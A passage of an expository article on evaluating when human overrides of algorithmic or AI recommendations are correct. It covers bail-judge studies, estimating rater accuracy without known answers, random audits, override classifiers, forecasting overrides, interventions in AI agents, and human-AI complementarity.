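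After allowing for chance differences between judges, the researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. About 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The people the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for everyone, so on average the judges detained safer people than they released.

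These percentages are shares of judges, not of overrides. A judge with a positive Δ may still have made many correct overrides, and the method doesn't identify which ones. It doesn't reliably identify the good judges either, because the estimate for each judge is noisy. But judges' skill did persist from the first half of their cases to the second. If a judge's first-half results predicted a misconduct rate 1 percentage point above the algorithm's, her second-half rate was on average 0.69 points above it.

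To find out why some judges did better, the researchers divided them into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They used a generous standard, counting a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% chance that she was doing worse than the algorithm. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its score in nearly the same way. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's releases from those facts alone. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, while the low-skill judges' were worse. The groups therefore seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out.

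The low-skill judges were less likely to release defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release defendants with aggravating factors, which did predict it. They also reacted more to unrelated events. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the high-skill judges put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug problems and ability to pay, but this is weak evidence because only 28 judges answered.

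The researchers also tested eight characteristics of the judges, and only a past career in law enforcement was clearly related to skill. Judges with that background were less likely to be in the high-skill group. With eight tests, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so this result is too weak a basis for choosing judges.

The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. Much of their "private" information was therefore already on paper, unlike the lemonade planner's knowledge of the festival, and the city could have added the useful parts to its algorithm.

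The most questionable assumption is that the straight line continues to a release rate of 100%. To check it, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, then assumed the best and worst cases for everyone that judge detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Assuming the best and worst cases for all detained defendants, without using the near-random assignment, would have given a useless range of 0% to 98%. The results also changed little when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% and 10% figures in the journal version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

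The finding comes from one city and one algorithm. By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a later analysis of the Dane County trial, the AI's recommendations alone misclassified defendants more often than the judge did and were unnecessarily harsh. The evidence falls well short of establishing the 90% figure as a general fact about judges, let alone about human overrides.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

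All of these methods need an outcome that someone can eventually observe. Some questions never get one, such as whether a faint line on an old X-ray was a fracture. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate when nobody knows the true answers. The method needs several people to answer the same questions and uses how often they agree.

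A simplified case shows why this is possible. Suppose doctors A, B and C read the same X-rays, each is as good at spotting fractures as at ruling them out, and their mistakes are independent. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If p stands for a doctor's accuracy, this leads to

2 × agreement(A, B) − 1 = (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1)

and the same holds for the other pairs. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the X-rays, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves (2p_A − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time, provided she does better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, without a single known answer.

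Dawid and Skene's method also handles questions with more than two answers and doctors who make some mistakes more often than others. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then recalculates how likely each answer is, with more weight on the reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Suppose half of the X-rays show a fracture, and A reports one where B and C do not. The odds of a fracture are

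(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.96

or a probability of about 49%. A majority vote would have ruled the fracture out, but A is reliable enough to almost balance the other two. For overrides, the raters could be the operator, the base model and a reviewer, and the label would be a probability instead of a 0 or a 1.

The method fails badly when raters share mistakes. Suppose B and C trained under the same teacher and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, while A is still right 90% of the time. A then agrees with each of them on 66% of X-rays. The same formula now ranks A, the most accurate doctor, last, with an estimated accuracy of 66% compared with 100% for B and C.

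People and machines that judge the same override are likely to make the same mistakes. A base model trained on doctors' past readings will tend to repeat their mistakes, and a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may lean towards it. An operator with private information also looks unreliable because she disagrees with everyone who lacks it, so the method is least trustworthy for the most important overrides.

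*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a related way to fill in selective labels: use the human decision as the label where humans consistently treat a kind of case the same way, and learn from recorded outcomes everywhere else. The risk is that if every judge in a city detains homeless defendants for no good reason, the model will learn to rate homeless defendants as dangerous. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), researchers tested an approach of this kind on simulated hotline decisions, with different assumptions about the experts' shared bias. It did better than the alternatives except in what the paper calls its failure mode.

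### Keeping labels coming once a classifier rejects overrides

An override classifier can itself prevent labels from being collected. Suppose a lender's loan officers sometimes approve applicants whom the AI would refuse, and the lender starts using a classifier to overturn some of these approvals. Those applicants get no loan, so nobody finds out whether they would have repaid.

Some of the classifier's mistakes then become permanent. Suppose that 70% of the loans that officers approve for self-employed applicants go well, but by bad luck only 4 of the first 10 did. The classifier scores these overrides at 40%, below the 50% cut-off, so the lender rejects all later ones and gets no new outcomes to correct the score. The chance of 4 or fewer of the 10 going well is about 1 in 21, so a classifier that deals with dozens of kinds of applicant will probably make this mistake at least once. The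 opposite mistake corrects itself, because the lender keeps making loans that the classifier overrates and sees them fail. Over time, most of the remaining errors are unjustified rejections, which don't show up in the lender's records.

The lender can fix this with a random audit, in which it lets through a random share of the rejected overrides. Suppose the officers make 1,000 overrides. The classifier accepts 600, of which 420 go well, and rejects 400. The lender picks 40 of the rejected ones at random and makes the loans anyway, and 16 go well. Each audited loan represents ten rejected ones, so about 160 of the 400 rejected overrides would have been correct, and the share of correct overrides is (420 + 160)/1,000, or 58%. Without this weighting, the lender would calculate (420 + 16)/640, or 68%, and think its officers better than they are. Because the audit covers only 40 loans, the true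 number of correct overrides among the rejected ones could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 220, but that is still narrower than the range of 0 to 400 that would be possible without an audit.

Audits cost money, though less than one might expect. With A for the cost of accepting a wrong override, D for the cost of discarding a correct one, and p for the classifier's probability, the expected cost of letting a rejected override through is

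(1 − p) × A − p × D

The average cost of an audit is zero at the cut-off and grows as the score falls. If both mistakes cost $100, auditing an override with a score of 45% costs $10 on average, while auditing one with a score of 5% costs $90. The lender can therefore audit many of the overrides that score just below the cut-off and only a few of those that score far below it. But it has to give every kind of override some chance of being audited and record that chance, because it needs both to calculate the weights.

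Which decisions need auditing depends on which action prevents the outcome from being observed. A bail court learns how a defendant behaves after release only if it releases him, so it lacks outcomes when it accepts a judge's decision to detain someone, but not when it rejects one. To get the missing outcomes, the court would have to overrule some of the detentions it would otherwise accept, chosen at random, which is much harder to justify than letting a few extra overrides through.

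*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes something close to a random audit at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm sets Zalando's prices, and category managers can override it with a bigger discount. Before the experiments, the researchers ranked these overrides by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. They then blocked overrides at random, without telling the managers. They randomised by groups of similar products, because a customer who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy a similar pair instead.

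The first experiment covered about 33,000 products for 15 days and included only the lower-ranked half of the overrides. Blocking them increased profit by 237%, which is less impressive than it sounds because some of these products were losing money to begin with. The second covered about 650,000 products for 13 days and included overrides of every rank. Blocking the upper half reduced profit, so these overrides had been helping. Blocking the lower half seemed to increase profit again, but this time the effect was not statistically significant.

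A score calculated in advance separated better overrides from worse ones, and only the random blocking could have shown this. But two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut a price to clear stock that is selling badly, and the benefit of freeing warehouse space may not appear until the end of the season.

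## Training a classifier on recorded overrides

An organisation that can label enough of its past overrides can train a classifier on them. The steps, in order, are to record each override, label it, build features from what people knew at the time, split the records by date, fit a model, calibrate its probabilities and set a threshold for acting on them. Most of the serious mistakes happen before the model is fitted, and they usually make the classifier look better in testing than it will be in use.

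### What to record

In the lemonade example, the log entry for the planner's override might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Lemonade, store 14, week of 6 July |
| Recommendation | 100 bottles, model version 3.2 |
| Override | 130 bottles |
| Reason | Local event: street festival on Saturday |
| Operator | Planner 7 |
| Time | Thursday 2 July, 10:42 |

The record includes the time of the override because it determines which facts the classifier may use. The version number matters because overrides that corrected a fault in version 3.1 are a poor guide to overrides of a version without that fault. The planner should enter her reason before the week's sales come in, since it is easy to find a good reason afterwards. The chain should also log the recommendations that planners accept, so that it can distinguish a planner who changes one forecast in fifty from one who changes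 half of them.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a similar record for clinicians who treat chronic diseases. It includes whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected the recommendation, and later the patient's outcome, such as blood pressure after 30 days. They also sort overrides into five types by cause. The clinician may know something missing from the chart, for example that the patient has stopped taking a medicine. She may have the same facts as the system but disagree about the treatment. She may agree but have no time during this visit, or have to follow a clinic rule instead. Or she may lack the skill or confidence to do what the system recommends.

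These types would make useful features, because an override based on facts the AI lacked is probably more likely to be correct than one made because the waiting room was full. But few clinicians would report that they overrode a recommendation because they didn't know how to carry it out, and Singh and colleagues expect to infer the type from patterns in the records. They work for a company, Altitude, and are still testing their design's predictions.

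### Labels that arrive late and features that arrive early

Once the organisation has chosen what it values and dealt with any missing outcomes, it can label each override using the definition of a correct one. Recent records can be skewed because some outcomes take longer to appear than others. A loan can fail within three months but takes years to be repaid in full. If a lender trains on all of this year's approvals that already have a result, most of them will be failures. It should use only approvals old enough for either result to have appeared.

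Features have the opposite problem. Every feature has to be something the chain knew at 10:42 on Thursday, but records assembled months later often contain more than that. Training on this later information is called *leakage*. Suppose the base model missed a product's sales by 10% in each of eleven months and by 130% in the twelfth, when a planner overrode it. Its average error was 10% before the override and 20% over the full year, and the entire increase comes from the month of the override being predicted. A classifier trained on the full-year figure will learn that overrides do well when the average error is high. It can't use this pattern on a new override, because that month's error isn't known yet.

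Weather is another common source of leakage. On Thursday the chain has only a forecast for Saturday, but by the following week its database may hold the actual temperature in the same column. The safest approach is to save the features at the moment of the override instead of reconstructing them later.

### Splitting the records by date

Testing the classifier on a random fifth of the records overstates how accurate it will be on new overrides. Suppose planners in 200 stores raised their lemonade forecasts in the same hot week, and nearly all of them were right. A random split puts about 160 of these overrides in the training set and 40 in the test set. The classifier will do well on the 40 because its training data includes outcomes from the same week, which it won't have for a new override.

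Splitting by date avoids this. The chain could train the classifier on records from January to August, calibrate it on September and October, and test it on November and December. The test would then resemble actual use, where the classifier has only past records. It would still be a poor measure of the classifier's accuracy on lemonade in July, so a chain with seasonal products should wait until it has two years of records.

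### Fitting and calibrating

The simplest common model is *logistic regression*. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the software finds these weights for the supermarket's overrides:

s = 0.29 − 0.2 × (change ÷ normal swing) + 0.05 × (base model's recent error in %)

The planner added 30 bottles, sales normally vary by 15, and the base model's recent forecasts have been off by 12%. Her score is 0.29 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.49, which gives a probability of 62%. If she had removed 30 bottles, the score would be 1.29 and the probability 78%. The results differ because the model uses the sign of the change to distinguish increases from cuts.

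A weighted sum fits some patterns poorly. Under these weights, a tiny change always scores between a large cut and a large increase, even if tiny changes rarely achieve anything. A *decision tree* can handle this pattern because it sorts cases using a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the change was a cut and whether it was bigger than the normal swing. Its probability is the share of correct overrides among past cases with the same answers. A tree with enough questions memorises its training data. A *random forest* reduces this problem by averaging many trees, each built from a random part of the data. *Boosted trees* are built one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

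Whichever model the chain uses, it should check the model's probabilities against the records from September and October. Suppose 200 of those overrides scored close to 80%, but only 136, or 68%, were correct. The chain should then read a raw score of 80% as 68%. Software can fit a curve that makes this correction, called calibration, for every score. If the curve always rises, the overrides stay in the same order, so calibration makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't make the classifier better at telling correct overrides from incorrect ones.

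### The threshold

Let B be the benefit of accepting an override that turns out to be right, and L the loss from accepting one that turns out to be wrong, both compared with following the AI. The earlier cut-off rule then becomes

p > L / (L + B)

If a wrong override loses $700 and a right one earns $300, the threshold for accepting an override is 700/(700 + 300), or 0.70. With a 62% chance of being right, the planner's override would lose 0.38 × $700 − 0.62 × $300 = $80 on average. The chain should therefore order the AI's 100 bottles, even though the override is more likely to be right than wrong.

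A threshold is only as reliable as the classifier's calibration. Under these stakes, accepting an override that has a 75% chance of being correct earns $50 on average. If the classifier outputs 75% when the true probability is 65%, accepting the override loses $50 on average.

The formula also assumes that L and B are about the same for all overrides with a given score. If they aren't, the chain can use separate figures for different kinds of override. It could also train a model to predict the gain in dollars. This makes the threshold unnecessary but takes more data, because a few extreme results can dominate the estimates.

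### Baselines

A classifier is worth having only if it does better than rules that need no classifier. Three such rules are to always follow the AI, to always follow the operator, and to accept overrides only from operators with good track records. Suppose a chain tests its classifier on 1,000 overrides, of which 600 were correct, and that L is $700 and B is $300 as before. The figures below are invented.

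| Rule | Overrides accepted | Correct among those accepted | Right decisions overall | Result compared with always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the AI | 0 | – | 40% | $0 |
| Always the operator | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | −$100,000 |
| Operators with good records | 250 | 76% | 53% | +$15,000 |
| Accept cuts, reject increases | 450 | 74% | 62% | +$18,000 |
| Classifier | 400 | 80% | 64% | +$40,000 |

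The classifier is worth $22,000 more here than the simple rule about cuts. Accuracy is a poor measure when the two mistakes have different costs. In the table, always following the operator leads to more right decisions than the track-record rule but loses $100,000.

Short track records are unreliable. A planner whose only three overrides were all correct has a perfect record, but her next override could still be wrong. One remedy is to add ten imaginary overrides to every record, six of them correct to match the average success rate of 60%. Her 3 out of 3 then becomes 9 out of 13, or 69%, while a colleague's 45 out of 50 becomes 51 out of 60, or 85%. Track records probably have some predictive value in other fields too, since Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges' skill partly persisted from the first half of their cases to the second.

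### Baker's 703 forecasts

The closest thing to a full worked example of an override classifier is a master's thesis, *Effect of Override Size on Forecast Value Add* (Baker, 2018). Baker used 703 forecasts from 19 business units of a sporting-goods manufacturer. Staff had raised 345 of them, cut 355 and left 3 unchanged. In *Lean Approach to Increasing Forecast Accuracy*, a poster from the early months of the project, Baker (2018) named Escalade Sports as the project's sponsor and predicted that small overrides would be indistinguishable from noise and add nothing, while large ones would improve accuracy.

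To separate small overrides from large ones, Baker split each product's sales history into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. He then divided each override by the spread of the remainder, which corresponds to the normal swing in the lemonade example. He measured the spread in three ways because a few odd months strongly affect a standard deviation but have less effect on the other two measures.

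His other features were meant to show where the statistical forecast had room for improvement. They included several averages of its percentage error and a test for *autocorrelation*, which here means that one period's miss helps to predict the next one. He set the minimum gain for a positive label at 5%. He then tried four types of model, with these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
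|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 80.1% | 85.7% | 69.7% |
| Random forest | 81.9% | 86.8% | 71.4% |
| Boosted trees | 80.8% | 90.1% | 63.6% |
| Logistic regression | 81.5% | 97.8% | 45.1% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of one class that the model recognises, and *specificity* is the share of the other class that it recognises. The differences in accuracy are too small to matter, since even a test on all 703 forecasts would leave an accuracy of 80% uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. The models do make different mistakes, however. Logistic regression almost never misses a member of the first class but misclassifies more than half of the second.

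Baker concluded that overrides helped more often when the statistical forecast was poor, when they were large compared with the normal variation, and when they lowered the forecast. In the logistic regression, the ratio of the override to the standard deviation was by far the strongest feature. Autocorrelation had no detectable effect.

The expectation on the poster was only half right, because large increases made the forecasts less accurate. The average error fell from 180% to 69% when staff cut the forecast, but rose from 54% to 200% when they raised it.

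### Testing the 80%

With a difference that large between cuts and increases, a firm might not need a classifier at all. If Baker's error figures are plain averages over the forecasts, they can be combined to show how three simple rules would have done:

| Rule | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always the statistical forecast | 118% |
| Always the staff's forecast | 134% |
| Accept cuts, reject increases | 62% |

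The rule about cuts would have roughly halved the error, but the test favors the rule because it uses the same 703 forecasts the rule came from. Percentage errors also exaggerate the contrast, because a forecast can fall below actual sales by at most 100% but exceed them by any amount. A few extremely optimistic increases could therefore account for much of the 200%.

How the rule would compare with the classifiers on accuracy is harder to say. A useful first step is to work out what pure guessing would score. If π is the share of test cases in the class that sensitivity refers to, then

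accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

For the decision tree, this gives π = (80.1 − 69.7) / (85.7 − 69.7), or 65%. The other three models give shares between 65% and 69%. Always predicting the more common outcome would therefore have been right about two-thirds of the time. The four models improved on that by 12 to 16 points, a much smaller gain than "80% accurate" suggests.

The accuracy of the rule about cuts depends on how many cuts and how many increases cleared the 5% mark, but Baker gives only average errors by direction. If half of the test cases were cuts and 67% of all overrides cleared the mark, the rule would be at most about 83% accurate. With the same totals, it would be 80% accurate if 97% of the cuts cleared the mark and 63% of the increases did not. The rule might therefore match the classifiers or fall well short of them, and a firm with similar records should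 test it before building anything more complicated.

Leakage is a bigger worry, because Baker's summary and slides don't specify which period the error features cover, or whether he split the forecasts by date or at random. If he averaged the statistical forecast's errors over a product's entire history, the features include the miss that the override was meant to correct. This would matter a great deal with his label. A forecast that misses by 4% can't improve by more than 4 points, so any override of it gets a 0. Information about that month's miss would therefore let a model rule out many overrides that it could not have ruled out when they were made. The spread of the remainder could leak in the same way.

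If there was leakage, the 80% is too high by an unknown amount. The finding about cuts and increases is more reliable, because staff recorded the direction of each override before the sales came in. Baker intended the classifier for use during planning meetings, where a flagged override would need more discussion and better documentation. Baker (2021) later recommended "nudges" to influence how people make overrides.

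### Thirty million forecasts

Khosrowabadi and colleagues had grocery records containing 30 million forecasts for 2019, one for each product, store and day. Planners changed 5% of them, or roughly 1.5 million, which is more than 2,000 times as many overrides as Baker had.

The researchers asked what leads planners to change a forecast and what makes a change improve it. For each question, they used a random forest to identify the most important factors and a decision tree to show how these factors work together. A random forest usually predicts better than a single tree, but it is harder to interpret because it combines hundreds of trees.

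Price, freshness and discounts strongly influenced whether planners stepped in. For example, planners paid more attention to very expensive products, according to KLU. But the size and direction of the change distinguished good changes from bad ones, and large cuts did better than large increases.

Baker found the same pattern in a different industry with far less data, so direction is worth including as a feature and testing as a baseline. Baker points to financial targets and to managers' closer scrutiny of cuts, while the grocery researchers point to optimism. A classifier can use the pattern whichever explanation is right. But if a firm stopped pressing its staff to meet sales targets, its increases might improve, and a classifier trained on the old records would continue to underrate them.

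Khosrowabadi and colleagues aimed to explain how planners behave. Their results help with choosing features, but they do not measure how well a classifier would judge future overrides. A firm also cannot simply borrow another firm's classifier, because the benefit of adjustments varied across the six datasets that Fildes and colleagues pooled.

### Models that predict overrides or disagreement

With override records, it is also easy to train a model to predict the operator's response instead of whether that response was correct, because every record includes the response but labeling who was right takes work. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained five types of model on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The models used inputs such as the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the doctor's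 identity to predict whether the doctor would accept or dismiss the alert.

Given one accepted and one dismissed alert, the best classifier, a neural network, could tell which was which 94% of the time. The researchers report its accuracy as 85% in one place and 88.5% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because accuracy has to lie between sensitivity and specificity, which were 87% and 83%. They also split the prescriptions into training and test sets at random, so the model could use a doctor's later habits to predict her earlier decisions.

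Even a perfect version of this model could not show whether a dismissal was correct. Suppose doctors dismiss 90% of alerts about duplicate prescriptions and 90% of alerts about kidney function. If 95% of the first group of dismissals are correct and only 30% of the second, the model still gives both kinds of alert the same score. Poly and colleagues suggest that the software could stay silent, or show a less intrusive message, when the model predicts that the doctor will dismiss an alert. A doctor who habitually ignores valid kidney warnings would then stop seeing them while prescribing, although the researchers would still email her a weekly report.

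The same thing can happen to an AI that learns from overrides, a problem Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. In their hypothetical example, 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians override a recommendation to start a certain heart-failure drug because they have never started a patient on it. A system that treats each override as evidence against the drug will stop recommending it, although the drug was the right choice and the clinicians needed help prescribing it. They report that recommendations gradually disappeared this way in their own deployment.

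Predicting disagreement is no better. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the human is right 95% of the time, the AI 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

P(disagree) = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23

The human is right in 0.19 / 0.23, or 83%, of these disagreements. In a second workplace where the human and the AI swap accuracies, they still disagree 23% of the time, but the human is right in only 17% of the disagreements. A model that predicts disagreement perfectly would produce the same scores in both workplaces, even though the sensible policy would be to side with the human in the first and the AI in the second.

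The size of a disagreement can also be a poor guide to where human input helps. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers looked for the three on which a human opinion would most improve a prediction of the paper's overall score. Picking the aspects on which human and AI differed most did substantially worse than the researchers' own rule, which picks aspects where the human's view is both hard to predict from the AI's and relevant to the overall score.

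If an AI gives papers 5, 6 and 7 for clarity and humans give the same papers 3, 4 and 5, they disagree every time, but subtracting 2 from the AI's scores would remove the disagreement without asking a human. The study can't show whether the AI or the humans were right, because it uses the human scores as the truth. Those scores are also only approximate, since another language model extracted them from the text of existing reviews.

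### Rejected actions of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks such as booking a flight through a series of actions, while users watch and can stop the agent, correct it or take over. These interventions provide a new kind of override record. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with a web-browsing agent, over more than 4,200 actions. They trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the user would step in.

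Training improved the accuracy of these predictions by 61 to 63% compared with the same language models before training. This comparison is weak because users intervened at only about one step in eight, so a model that never predicts an intervention would be right 87.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also measured how well the models identified the rare interventions and predicted their timing. In a separate user study, people rated agents with the prediction model 36.8% more useful, so the predictions seem to help an agent decide when to ask.

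*MILE* (2025), a study of robots that learn when people take over the controls, compared its model with a baseline that always predicts "no intervention". Participants intervened 30 to 40% of the time, so this baseline would be right 60 to 70% of the time. The study's model beat both the baseline and a neural network trained on earlier rounds of data.

Both studies predict whether a person will intervene, but neither has a label for whether the intervention was correct. Users in the web study intervened for several reasons. Some corrected clear mistakes, such as an agent repeating a useless action. Some had a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, and on matters of taste the user is right almost by definition. Others took over as a precaution, and some of them may have stopped an agent that was about to succeed. A model trained on all these interventions together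 would learn to predict users' nervousness as well as agents' mistakes.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether intervention helps. It uses agents that handle orders and returns in a simulated shop and randomly selects which of their proposed actions to review, so differences in later success show the effect of the reviews. In one case, the review replaced an invalid exchange and the agent went on to complete the task. The features are also suitable because they describe the situation when the agent proposes an action. They include whether the action would change a customer's records, whether the customer has already confirmed something, and whether the agent has made an earlier error.

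Like the car-parts experiment, random reviews measure an average benefit, not whether a particular user was right to reject a particular action. A developer could also use a simulated shop to find that out. They could save the shop's state when the user rejects the action, run the agent's action, then restore the state, run the user's alternative, and compare the outcomes. Each version would need several runs because agents behave somewhat randomly.

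## When a third model can beat both the human and the AI

An override classifier chooses between the human's answer and the AI's instead of producing its own. It can therefore do better than both only if they make different mistakes and it can often tell which one is wrong. Researchers use the term *complementarity* for cases where a human and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

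### Picking a side

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 X-rays for fractures and gets 90% of them right. A doctor checks the same X-rays and gets 80% right. Their mistakes are independent, so the doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 180 |
| AI wrong | 80 | 20 |

They disagree on 260 X-rays, or 26%, and the doctor is right in 80 of these disagreements, or 31%. If a classifier picks the right party in a share q of the disagreements, then

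accuracy = P(both right) + q × P(disagree) = 0.72 + 0.26q

Always siding with the AI gives 90% accuracy. A classifier that picks the right party in 80% of the disagreements reaches 92.8%, and one that always picks the right party reaches 98%. No override classifier can correct the remaining 2% of cases, because the doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer and there is no override to judge.

Tossing a coin in each disagreement would give 85% accuracy, which is worse than ignoring the doctor. The AI is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%, so a classifier has to be right in more than 69% of them to beat it.

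A classifier can also separate better overrides from worse ones without improving accuracy. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the hospital should accept only overrides that are more likely than not to be correct. The classifier therefore helps only if it finds a group of overrides, even a small one, that are mostly correct. Suppose it sorts the 260 overrides into 100 that are correct 45% of the time and 160 that are correct 22% of the time. The hospital should still reject them all, and its accuracy stays at 90%. If the classifier instead finds 60 overrides of which 48 are correct, accepting those fixes 48 of the AI's mistakes and adds 12 new ones, which raises accuracy to 93.6%.

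When the answer is a quantity, a third model can also blend the two answers. If the base model forecasts 100 bottles, the planner forecasts 130 and the store sells 118, the average of 115 misses by 3, while the better of the two forecasts misses by 12. Blending can also do worse than choosing one forecast. If the store sells 125, the average misses by 10 and the planner by only 5.

### Mistakes in common

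Assuming independent mistakes is optimistic, because some X-rays, such as those where a hairline fracture barely shows, are hard for everyone. Suppose the AI and the doctor are as accurate as before but are both wrong on 60 X-rays instead of 20. The best possible accuracy falls from 98% to 94%. They now disagree on only 180 X-rays, and the doctor is right in 40 of them. A classifier that picks the right party in 80% of disagreements would reach 90.4%, which is too small an improvement on the AI's 90% to justify building it.

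Researchers can measure this overlap as the correlation between the human's errors and the AI's. The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and about 0.33 in the example with 60 shared mistakes. If the doctor made every mistake the AI made, it would be 0.67, and no classifier could improve on the AI.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap on 3,957 questions like those people face when checking AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. They compared the most common answer among three human raters with the answer from Claude Sonnet, a language model.

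| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Humans right | 62.5% |
| AI right | 65.3% |
| Humans right, AI wrong | 12.7% |
| AI right, humans wrong | 15.5% |
| At least one right | 78.0% |

The human and the AI were both wrong on 22% of the questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78% accuracy. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13%, and the limit would have been 87%. There was still a lot of room for improvement, partly because the researchers had chosen tasks on which AI models did badly. On questions held back for testing, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41. The correlation between the errors of Sonnet and a second model, Gemini, was higher (0.60), so a human was a more useful partner for either model than the other model was.

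These raters answered without seeing the AI's answer, but an operator who overrides a recommendation has usually seen it first. In another part of the study, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the human answer was right 20.6% of the time, down from 36.7% without help. The drop was similar with a different kind of help from Gemini, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall human accuracy changed by no more than two points either way, so a firm that tracked only that figure would miss the drop. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't establish the cause. But a firm that estimates the value of overrides from people who worked without the AI will probably overestimate it.

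Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show mathematically why shared errors matter even to a perfectly rational person. Someone who knows exactly how reliable the AI is can benefit from any new information in its answers, but someone who doesn't can be sure of benefiting only if the AI's errors tend to run in the opposite direction from her own, or if the overlap between their errors is small compared with the AI's accuracy and her own uncertainty. Byun and Wilder also measured the correlation between GPT-5's errors and people's, which was 0.216 for predicting the results of social science experiments and 0.963 for forecasting questions about events and prices. Telling the model to argue against the obvious view lowered both correlations, but only one of the 12 changes they tried to the model's instructions made a correlation negative.

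The 0.963 figure probably overstates how similarly the two reasoned. Forecast errors include luck, and two people who both give a coin toss a 50% chance will always miss by the same amount in the same direction. The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.514. Answering 50% to every yes/no question would give 0.25, so the selection of questions or the scale may be unusual.

### The absorption objection

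Even where the mistakes differ, there is an argument that an override classifier can't be of lasting use:

1. A classifier improves on the AI only by finding cases in which the AI is probably wrong.
2. In a yes/no task, if the AI is probably wrong, the opposite answer is probably right.
3. Developers could build whatever the classifier uses to find these cases into the AI.
4. The improved AI would then give the right answer by itself, and the human would add nothing.

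What the classifier learns about the AI's faults could be used to correct the AI directly, without overrides. Suppose the X-ray AI misreads 60% of the images from one old scanner. A classifier trained on overrides will learn to accept overrides of those images. But the hospital could instead reverse the AI's answer on every image from that scanner and be right 60% of the time without asking a doctor. It could probably do better by retraining the AI.

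Everything depends on the third premise. It holds if the classifier uses only recorded data, because the AI could use the same data. It fails if the human's decision itself carries information that the data lack. If X stands for everything on record about a case, the question is whether

P(AI wrong | X, human overrides) > P(AI wrong | X)

Suppose two stores have identical records of past sales, prices and weather, and the planner raises the forecast for only one of them because she knows about a festival there. If the stores she picks tend to sell more than the matching stores, her choices provide information that no model could have extracted from the records.

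Settling this requires comparing cases that look the same on record, rather than averages. In the first X-ray example, the AI is wrong 10% of the time overall and 31% of the time when the doctor disagrees. Some of that difference could come from the old scanner, if doctors have noticed that the AI makes more mistakes on its images.

The second premise fails when there are more than two options, because ruling out the AI's answer doesn't show which of the others is right, whereas the doctor's override at least proposes one. The third premise may be true in principle but of no use to a hospital that isn't allowed to modify the AI it bought, or that has too few images to teach a model what an experienced radiologist notices. In those cases a classifier could be useful for years, although a better AI would eventually make it redundant.

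An organisation can check which situation it is in by training a second model on the same records to predict the right answer, without any information about the human's decision. If that model does as well as the override classifier, the organisation should use it to correct the AI and stop paying for the overrides. This recommendation follows from the argument, not from an experiment.

### Cases that look the same to the algorithm

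Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a more careful version of this check. Ideally, one would take patients with identical X-rays and see whether a doctor can tell the sick from the healthy. Identical X-rays hardly exist, so the researchers look for patients whom the available algorithms cannot tell apart:

1. Choose the class of models that the hospital could realistically use.
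2. Sort the patients into groups within which none of these models can predict who is ill.
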